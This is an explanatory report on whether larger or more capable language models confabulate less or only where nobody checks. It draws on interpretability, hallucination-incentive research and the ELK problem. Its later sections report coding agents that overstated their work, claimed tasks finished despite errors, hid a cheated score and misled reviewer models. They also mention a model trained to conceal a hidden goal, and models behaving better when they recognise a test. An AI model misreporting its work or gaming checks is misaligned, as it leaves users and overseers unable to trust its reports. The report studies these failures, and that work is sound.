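# Does Scale Reduce Confabulation in Language Models or Only Move It?

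## What confabulation means when a language model describes itself

A language model confabulates when it gives a plausible, sincere-sounding account that isn't based on the thing it describes, with no intent to deceive. In March 2025, for example, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel internal routes to the correct answer, 95, and neither included a carrying step. But when they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, saying it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

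A language model learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Users ask these assistants why they gave an answer, whether they ran the tests, or what they would do in another situation. Any statement a model makes about itself is a self-report, and people who rely on models need to know which ones to believe.

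One view, the training account, is that confabulation comes from how developers train models and declines as capability and training improve. The other, the relocation account, is that improvement removes confabulation where somebody checks the claims but leaves or increases it elsewhere. No single text sets out this dispute, but there is material for both accounts in research on hallucination, introspection and faithfulness (the degree to which an explanation names the factors that actually determined the model's answer).

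### How the model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside the network by building an approximate copy that replaces its neurons with more readable units called features. A feature becomes active for a recognizable kind of content, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers traced which features drive which others and drew a graph of the steps behind a single output.

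The graph for 36 + 59 has two routes. On the rough route, features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds one for a sum near 92. On the exact route, features for a number ending in 9 feed a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which feeds one for a sum ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95. The model's explanation was partly right, because it does look up 6 + 9 in a memorized table of one-digit sums. The rest of the explanation, carrying the 1 and adding the tens separately, matches nothing in the graph.

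Lindsey and colleagues repeated the tracing on the longer conversation that included the question about method, and found the same features behind the 95. They also tested the 6-and-9 feature on a journal citation, where the model has to add volume number 36 to 1959 to predict the year of publication. When they swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which is good evidence that such features cause the answer. However, the method gives its users a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the copy only approximates the original network.

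The graph also traces the number 95, not the words about carrying, so any account of where those words came from is an inference. Lindsey and colleagues say the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text. It learned to do sums separately, as training gradually adjusted its internal connections, and this produced a method that the text had no reason to describe. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the same explanation but says only that it "may" be the reason.

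### Grounding, hallucination and lying

The answer about carrying is false, but its falsehood doesn't make it a confabulation. If the explanation came from imitation, the model would have given the same one whatever it had done internally. A self-report is grounded when the state or process it describes causes it, so a change in that state or process would change the report.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of several Claude models, treats grounding and accuracy as separate requirements. A model might correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the standard network design) because it learned the phrase in training, not because it inspected its own architecture. "Confabulation" is a strong word for so harmless a sentence, but the sentence is ungrounded, like the carried 1. A report can also be grounded but inaccurate,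 like the reading on a thermometer that is always two degrees high. A test that scores only whether self-reports are true can therefore count recitation as self-knowledge.

The study also requires internality, which means that the state must influence the report from within rather than through text the model has already produced. For example, a model might reread its own odd replies and conclude that a user has tricked it into bypassing its safeguards. That report is grounded, but anyone with the transcript could have made it, so it doesn't show privileged access, the advantage a model has in describing itself over an outside observer with the same evidence.

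A hallucination is a confident false statement, usually about the outside world. Anthropic traced one way it arises in Claude, where a circuit that is active by default leads the model to say that it lacks the information to answer. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates features for known entities, which switch this circuit off. When the model is asked about an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the circuit stays on and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model asserted that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur naturally when the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person.

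Writers often use the two words interchangeably, and Anthropic uses "confabulate" for these invented answers about half-familiar names. Keeping them apart is useful in practice because a reader can look up whether Batkin plays chess but not how a model did a sum. Also, training a model to decline questions about unfamiliar people does not necessarily affect what it says about its own arithmetic.

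To lie, a speaker must have access to the truth and say something else in order to mislead. The addition study gives no evidence that Haiku had a description of its two routes and withheld it. A separate experiment came much closer to concealment. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, which was to satisfy the biases of the models that score outputs during training. The variant tended not to reveal this goal when asked directly, although researchers could find features for it inside the network.

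Some cases are harder to classify. When a user asks Claude for the cosine of a large number that it cannot easily compute, it sometimes gives an answer and claims to have run a calculation, but Anthropic's researchers found no trace of one. Anthropic calls this bullshitting, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speaking without caring whether the words are true. This report counts it as confabulation because there is no evidence of an intent to mislead. The missing trace doesn't prove that no calculation took place, because the researchers' method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

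### Confabulation in people

The word "confabulation" comes from medicine. Patients with certain memory disorders, such as Korsakoff syndrome, fill gaps in memory with invented events and believe what they say. Clinicians have called this "honest lying".

Healthy people do something similar when they explain their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who judged four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, yet shoppers preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behavior using shared theories about what makes a reason plausible, without observing the process that produced the behavior. Lindsey and colleagues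 give a similar explanation for the model's claim that it carried the 1, except that the model draws on training text instead of shared theories.

In a 2005 study of choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. In the rest, they justified a choice they had never made, sometimes by pointing to details that only the wrong face had. The experimenters knew these reasons were confabulated because they had made the swap. Research on models often uses the same technique, though similar results in people and models do not show that the mechanism is the same.

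### Four kinds of self-report

Self-reports differ in what could prove them wrong. In the addition case, the model reports its reasons for an answer. The internal tracing just described can check such a report, but Anthropic said it takes a few hours of human effort even for prompts of tens of words. A faster method is to add a hint to the question, see whether the answer changes, and then check whether the explanation mentions the hint. This check matters because, when Anthropic gave Claude a hint about the answer to a hard math problem, Claude sometimes worked backwards, finding intermediate steps that would lead to the suggested result.

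Other self-reports describe work the model has done. For example, a coding assistant might write that it ran the full set of tests and that they all passed. The ground truth is usually a log of the commands it issued and the files it left behind. A report that draws on this log is grounded, even though the log is outside the model. The claim to have calculated a cosine also describes work done, but there is no such log of arithmetic done inside the model.

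A model can also predict its own behavior, for instance by stating that it would refuse to help forge an invoice. Researchers can test this prediction by putting the model in that situation many times and counting the refusals, since its outputs vary from run to run. The count can mislead if the model recognizes that it is probably in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. The model may also predict correctly by using general knowledge of how AI assistants behave, so a test of self-knowledge needs to compare its predictions with an outside predictor's.

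Reports of internal states, such as "I am not sure about this" or "I was thinking about the sea", are the hardest to check. Experimenters can compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, but this tests the report's accuracy, not its grounding. To check a report of a passing thought, they need to know the model's state independently. They can do this through concept injection, which inserts a known concept's activity pattern into the network. There is no agreed ground truth for a claim to feel something.

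The relocation account also depends on dividing self-reports into checked claims, whose truth somebody tests during training or evaluation, and unchecked claims, which nobody tests. Which of the four kinds a claim belongs to does not determine whether it is checked. A statement about test results is easy to check, but it remains unchecked if no one compares it with the log.

### Three meanings of "scale"

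The question of whether scale reduces confabulation is ambiguous because people use "scale" to mean at least three things. One is the size of a model and the computing power used to train it. Another is general capability, which researchers can measure separately. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, combines many tests into a single numerical measure without assuming anything about how capability depends on training compute. The third is whatever newer models have that older ones lacked, including honesty training, such as teaching Claude to decline questions it cannot answer.

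Newer models are not necessarily larger. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins (lower is better). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article, Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent gains in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The figures below, from the same account, show loss alongside Anthropic's internal capability index.

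| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Losses are comparable only within one company's models. The three Sonnets grew more capable with no change in loss, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a lower capability score. Loss reflects data and design as well as size, but the table shows that a more capable model need not have a stronger pretrained base.

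Other evidence supports this. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and from the move to reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. Pretraining has improved again since then. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives pretraining more of the credit and argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that later techniques mostly draw out abilities the base model already has.

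Post-training can change self-reports even when the base model stays fixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* compared released Claude models with variants that had the same pretrained base but were post-trained to avoid refusals. Some of the older released models were reluctant to do introspective exercises, and their variants did better. Comparing last year's model with this year's therefore mixes all three meanings of scale, and any of them could explain a fall in confabulation.

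Only comparisons between models of different sizes in the same family come close to isolating the effect of scale. Kaplan's article compares four Claude models that went through post-training in the same batch, though it measures misaligned behavior, not confabulation. The misalignment score fell as the pretrained base grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most evaluation awareness and may have behaved better because it recognized the test. Even a clean comparison of this kind would not separate the effect of size from that of capability, since the larger model in a family is nearly always more capable.

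## The case that training causes confabulation and better training removes it

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed argument for the training account, though it concerns facts about the world rather than self-reports. It argues that learning to predict text produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true, and that later training fails to remove them because developers judge models by tests that reward guessing.

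The paper's opening example is the birthday of its lead author, Adam Kalai. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

### Why predicting text leads to errors

Pretraining teaches a model to give high probability to text like its training data, without labeling any statement as true or false. A model could avoid errors by reciting its training text or answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then be a poor model of language. A good model has to assign probability to sentences it has never seen, and some of those are false.

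To put a number on this, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements and half are random picks from the plausible errors. Any language model can take this test. If there are |E| plausible errors, the model counts as accepting a statement when it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The rate at which it misjudges items sets a floor under the rate at which it writes errors:

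error rate in writing ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures calibration by comparing how much of the model's writing lies above the threshold with how much real text does.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. If the model accepts a false statement, it generates that statement with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice the 1/(2|E|) probability that the test picks it. The model rejects a valid statement if it gives that statement a probability of 1/|E| or less. If the model is calibrated, the share of its output at or below this threshold equals the share of real text there. Valid statements can contribute at most |V|/|E| to that share, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so errors must make up the rest.

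A birthday question illustrates the bound. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. A model with no information gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is just under the threshold, so it rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore gets half the test wrong, and the bound implies that nearly every birthday it writes will be wrong.

The bound is informative only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues show that δ should be small after pretraining, because a model that gave too much or too little probability to everything above the threshold could improve its training score by rescaling those probabilities. This fits OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

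For arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, the minimum error rate is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Alan Turing used the same quantity to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since these appear many times.

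Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because it reads text in chunks of several letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. A better model can therefore fix miscounting, but reasoning can't supply a birthday that is missing from the training data.

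The bound applies only to models that remain calibrated to their training text, so it does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list, does arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. Post-training could in principle move a language model toward the same behavior.

### The arithmetic of guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with probability p of being right scores p on average if it guesses and zero if it abstains, so any guess, even a birthday picked at random, beats "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers out of ten. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6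 for a fair response with hallucinations.

Their remedy is to penalize errors and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. The average value of a guess is then p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is above zero only when p exceeds t. For a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.)

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
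|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, shows how much the choice of scoring matters. It reports results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. On accuracy alone o4-mini is ahead, but with a penalty of 1 for each error, it scores about −56 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini about −5. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test came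 from declining more questions, not from having less knowledge.

They also tried a simple safeguard on four frontier models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This cut errors in every model, but it also cut accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, although its score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. Once the questions stated how errors would count, the safeguard raised scores at every penalty.

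However, stating the rule was not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment shows that common scoring works against one useful fix, but it involved no training, so it does not show that changing benchmarks would produce more honest models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations influence models through developers, who build and choose them with scores in mind.

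### Alexander's shameless guesser

Scott Alexander made a similar argument in plainer terms in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, March 2026). He objects to the word "hallucination" because it suggests a bizarre malfunction, when the behavior resembles what students do in exams. As a schoolchild, Alexander guessed on multiple-choice questions, but he never wrote "Thomas Edison" when asked for an inventor he didn't know, even though that might be right one time in ten. Hardly any student would risk the embarrassment of being caught inventing a whole essay about the cotton gin, with a made-up historian as its source, for a one-in-a-million chance of a better grade.

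Language models have no such shame, in Alexander's account, and their whole training consists of guessing the next word. Over trillions of attempts, even wild guesses are sometimes rewarded. Alexander says a model therefore starts out hallucinating all the time, and companies use post-training to bring the rate down to a level they find acceptable. He sees hallucination as an alignment failure because the model makes the guesses that training rewarded, while users want useful advice.

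Contrary to Alexander's claim, training does punish wrong guesses. Pretraining scores a model on the probability it gave to the word that came next. A model that put all its probability on "Smith" after "my friend Mr." would score very badly whenever the name was Jones, so it does best by spreading probability over surnames according to how common they are. A single confident name appears only when the software picks one word from that distribution.

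A more contentious claim is that the model knows its answer is unlikely to be right. Alexander's evidence is that features related to deception become active when a model hallucinates. The essay was originally titled "Lies, Not Hallucinations", but friends talked Alexander out of it because the model has no better answer to hide. Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 5 gives some independent support for the idea that models sound surer than they are. It found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. But the invented chess career of Michael Batkin, described earlier, came from false recognition, not bluffing. False recognition and bluffing may need different remedies, since a model can only report doubt that it has registered.

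### From facts to self-reports

Alexander, and Kalai and colleagues, write about facts, but much of their reasoning also applies to self-reports. Human writing is full of confident explanations, and very few people write that they have no idea how they added two numbers. The training text gives Claude 3.5 Haiku no way to tell a true account of how it adds 36 and 59 from a false one, just as it gives a model no way to identify the right date for a birthday missing from the data.

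Models give scattered guesses for birthdays missing from their training text, such as DeepSeek's three dates, but the text about addition mostly describes one method, carrying the 1. A model trained on this text will probably give the same false explanation each time it is asked how it adds. Asking twice and comparing the answers, which caught many errors on SimpleQA, would then miss the error. The comparison with birthdays is also only an analogy, because the theorem assumes training text that is valid for the question asked, and a description of carrying is true of the person who wrote it but false of the model.

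Post-training can make the problem worse. Human raters cannot see inside the network, so when a model explains how it reached 95, they can only judge whether the explanation is clear and plausible. They are likely to find "I don't know how I did that" unhelpful, and WildBench's grading instructions suggest that it would score poorly. Neither version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues measures how raters treat such admissions, so the claim that raters penalize them is an inference.

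An error penalty does little if the rater can't detect the errors. Suppose a model's explanation has a 10% chance of being true, and the rater notices one false explanation in ten. The rater then accepts the explanation 91% of the time. If an accepted explanation earns 1 point and a rejected one loses 3, the model averages 0.91 − 0.09 × 3 = 0.64 points by giving the explanation and zero by admitting ignorance. If the rater caught every false explanation, giving it would average 0.10 − 0.90 × 3 = −2.60 points.

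If training causes confabulation, developers have practical ways to reduce it. They can compare models' claims about finished work with logs, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports fewer false claims of completed tasks than in earlier models. They can also train models on self-reports whose truth they know, hoping that the models will then report accurately in other cases. Even a model with no access to its own workings can learn to answer honestly. When asked how it did a sum, it can say that it cannot observe this, and then offer the method taught in school as one way to do it.

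### Is capability enough?

The training account covers two different expectations. One is that greater capability alone will be enough to remove confabulation, because a model that knows more and reasons better has fewer gaps to fill. The other, held by Kalai and colleagues, is that incentives have to change as well. They point out that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no findable answer, and that a model that searches the web still gains by guessing when the search fails.

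A model also doesn't need to be large to admit ignorance, and greater knowledge can make it harder to judge when to abstain. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline to answer a question in the language, but a model with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

The best evidence for the effect of capability comes from *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026), which uses "confabulation" to mean errors of factual recall. The researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from fields with millions of publications to niches with fewer than 50. They checked the references with an automated system and scored each from 0 to 1 for how well its title, authors, date and other details matched a real publication.

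Scores rose with the number of parameters in the model (the adjustable values that training sets) and the number of publications on the topic. In 16 models of known size, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, these two numbers explained 60% of the variation in scores. The relation followed an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and nearly straight in the middle. In the middle, ten times as many parameters added about 0.22 to the score in three of the four model families, and ten times as many publications added about 0.08. By these figures, a topic with a thousandth as many publications needs a model roughly ten times larger to reach the same score.

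This supports the first view, but only to a limited extent. Models of every size do worse on rare topics, as the theory of facts that appear only once predicts. The prompt also required ten references and forbade commentary, so a model that followed instructions could not say that it knew only four. Smith and colleagues measured how much models can recall, which gives little evidence about what models do when recall fails.

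### Right, wrong and unanswered

A benchmark that allows models to abstain can separate the two. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on hard questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, which they must answer from memory. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes three results for each model. Accuracy is the share of questions it gets right. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not right, which also include partial answers and refusals.

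Net scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, on a scale from −100 to 100. The top score was 33 in April 2026 and 44 in September. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the new set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54.

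The table shows how often three models were wrong and how often they declined to answer, as percentages calculated from the published figures and rounded to whole numbers. Only rows with the same version of the test are directly comparable.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | v1, April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 |
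| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1, September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the new set, but when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions, and may have had less knowledge, but it was wrong on only about one question in twenty. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Carbon about 45. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate on the new set, at 4%.

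Earlier results also show that accuracy and restraint do not always go together. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but fifteenth for avoiding hallucination. The lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' September list, 1%, belonged to a small model, MiniCPM5-1B. Its result confirms that abstaining takes little capability, since a model could score 0% by declining every question. It is harder to abstain only when the answer would have been wrong.

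These results favor the view that incentives matter separately from capability. More capable models can answer more questions, which is part of the reason total errors have fallen. But the most capable models differ widely in how they respond to questions they cannot answer, and developers appear to have a good deal of control over this.

A comparison within one company's models supports this. In September 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, on the public part of AA-Omniscience. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score of 57 was slightly below Mythos 5's, within the margin of error, and ahead of every other Claude model. Because the benchmark subtracts one point for each wrong answer and the net score hardly changed, the increases in right and wrong answers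 must have been nearly equal. If each wrong answer subtracted three points instead, each additional pair of one right and one wrong answer would lower the score by two points.

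## The case that confabulation moves to claims nobody checks

The relocation account starts from the fact that penalties work only on errors graders detect. Training can remove the false self-reports that graders catch, but it creates no incentive against the ones they miss. If models also become more persuasive as they improve, graders will miss a larger share of these reports.

Suppose a model fails at 40% of its tasks but always reports success, and a grader catches three-quarters of the false reports. The rest, covering 10% of all tasks, get through. A newer model fails at only 20% of its tasks, but its reports are so convincing that the grader catches only a quarter of the false ones. False reports now get through on 15% of tasks, although the model fails half as often. With other numbers, false reports could fall everywhere but more slowly where nobody checks, which is a milder version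 of the account and easier to defend.

### The translator and the simulator

The theory behind the account comes from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans would let a thief steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond in place. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. The problem is to train a second part, the reporter, to use this information when someone asks whether the diamond is still in the vault.

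An obvious method is to train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this method could produce. The direct translator translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

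| Situation | What a person would believe | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Diamond is there | Diamond is there | Diamond is there |
| Theft in full view | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone |
| Theft with clumsy camera tampering | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone |
| Theft with undetectable tampering | Diamond is there | Diamond is gone | Diamond is there |

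The training data can include only the first three situations, because people would label the fourth wrongly. The reporters give identical answers in those three, so they score the same, and more data of the same kind would not separate them. Labeling mistakes favor the human simulator. If people mislabel two questions in a hundred, the human simulator copies the mistakes and matches all 100 labels, while the direct translator matches 98.

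OpenAI cites a similar case in medicine, where an image classifier learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of the features of the disease. Its answers looked correct on the training data because the hospital and the disease were correlated there.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose a question about the outside world, but a model describing itself could also be either a direct translator or a human simulator. Asked how it added 36 and 59, a direct translator would describe two routes, one rough and one exact. A human simulator would say that it carried the 1, because readers expect that answer. This would be a confabulation even if it were true, because the simulator would have based it on what it predicts about the reader rather than on its own computation.

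### Why size could favor the simulator

Since scores can't distinguish the two reporters, developers might try to favor the simpler one. At first this seems to help the direct translator, which only has to find where the predictor represents the diamond, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world.

However, simulating a person doesn't get more complex as the predictor grows, while translation may. The translator can easily find the diamond if the predictor represents the world as solid objects, but it needs more steps to conclude that "the diamond is in the room" if the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields. Beyond some size, simulating a person could be simpler than translating. A penalty on computing time has the same problem, though Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about it because a translator can reuse work the predictor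 has already done.

This part of the argument bears most directly on scale, but it shows only what could happen. Christiano and colleagues look for any case, however unlikely, in which a training strategy would fail, and they admit that the physics example is not very realistic. They give no evidence that larger models become human simulators.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a later contest for solutions, describe a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state, which a human simulator mostly ignores. But a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video. Its answers would then depend on the state without describing it. Tests of whether a self-report is grounded can fail in the same way, so they need to check that the report changes in the right way when the state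 changes, not just that it changes.

### Greenblatt's experience with Claude

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described behavior that fits the relocation account in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He drew mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. They did this mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program could not easily check.

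In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert some code to run asynchronously, which lets a program do other things while it waits, and to allow interruptions at various points. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It did not implement the interruptions or test anything, and the existing tests passed only because they still ran the old code. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

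Another time, a model ran a script to set up new machines and reported that the task was done, even though the script had returned error messages. He discovered the failure when he tried to use the machines. A third model, which he had asked to merge several attempts at a scored task, did not mention that one of them had got its score by cheating, but said so at once when he asked. He almost never saw a model volunteer doubts about the quality of its own work.

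It is unclear whether this counts as confabulation. The models had a record of what they had done and usually answered direct questions truthfully, so the summaries may have been misleading omissions. But a model could also have based its summary on what a successful report looks like, and consulted the record only when questioned later. Greenblatt suspects a combination of learned habits, motivated reasoning and confabulation, and sees no sign of a deliberate plan. In some cases that look worse than omission, models falsely stated that they had completed a checklist, using a fixed sentence they had to output before they could stop work.

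The excuses for stopping come closer to the definition of confabulation. Opus 4.5 sometimes said it had run out of time when there was no time limit. When Greenblatt questioned it, it agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to finish. This admission may be as ungrounded as the excuse. Greenblatt gives it little weight because the model probably couldn't observe its own reasons much better than another model could infer them from the transcript.

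This evidence is mostly one researcher's experience, with few counts and no controlled comparison. Greenblatt says his use is unusual because he often runs models for long periods without supervision on tasks near the limit of their abilities. He expects such problems to be much rarer when people work closely with a model on ordinary programming. On some kinds of task he saw cheating well over half the time, but he doesn't know how far that figure applies elsewhere. He also finds it hard to tell misleading behavior from lack of skill.

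Another group, AI Digest, provides some support in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, which covers 16 models that each ran for dozens to hundreds of hours in a project called AI Village. The group saw many self-serving falsehoods when the models apparently should have known better, but it found no case in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then did so.

### Grading incentives and added checks

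Greenblatt's main explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards the wrong behavior on tasks that are hard to grade. If a visible failure lowers the score and a silent omission does not, training teaches a model to skip the difficult part and leave it out of the summary. This would explain why the models tended to skip the parts they were most likely to get visibly wrong, and why they avoided testing a whole program and preferred narrow tests they could expect to pass. He presents this explanation as a guess, and his evidence comes from using the finished models, so it does not show what their training rewarded. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* raises the same concern about models that try to do well only "in ways that can be checked".

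One response is to add more checks. Greenblatt had separate copies of the model review the work, which helped. However, the write-ups sometimes misled reviewers into overrating the work, and reviewers often missed cheating unless he told them what kind to look for. Their judgment also seemed to get somewhat worse when the system doing the work was already using regular reviews to decide what to do next. He suspects that such a system learns to satisfy reviewers in general. He estimates that measures he designed for particular problems resolved about 80% of one and about 50% of another.

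His comparison of the two models is weak evidence that the problem moved from unfinished work to cheating. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly unfinished much less often than Opus 4.5. He credits this mostly to its larger context window, the amount of text it can work with at once, which grew from 200,000 to 1 million tokens (words or parts of words). He also saw far more cheating from Opus 4.6, but he had begun to assign tasks where cheating was more likely at about the time he changed models, which may explain the increase.

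### What Greenblatt expects to improve

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave a chance of about 70% that within a year the behavior would become much rarer, or at least stop being one of the main obstacles to using the models, and a chance of about 45% that it would almost disappear. Both forecasts are for work as hard for the new models as his own work was for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so good results on a fixed set of old tasks would not be enough to confirm them. He was less sure about overselling than about models stopping early for no good reason.

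He thought it very likely that similar behavior would persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, where human experts often disagree, programs can't verify the result, and judging an answer may be nearly as hard as producing one. He also expected it, with less confidence, on tasks that are merely quite hard to check, and in subtler forms on easier ones.

The forecasts partly agree with both accounts. Companies lose business when customers notice that a model has left work unfinished, so they have a reason to fix visible failures, which fits the training account. Greenblatt doubts that commercial pressure alone will fix failures that are harder to measure. The forecasts run to April 2027, so it is too early to score them.

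### Plausible errors in larger models

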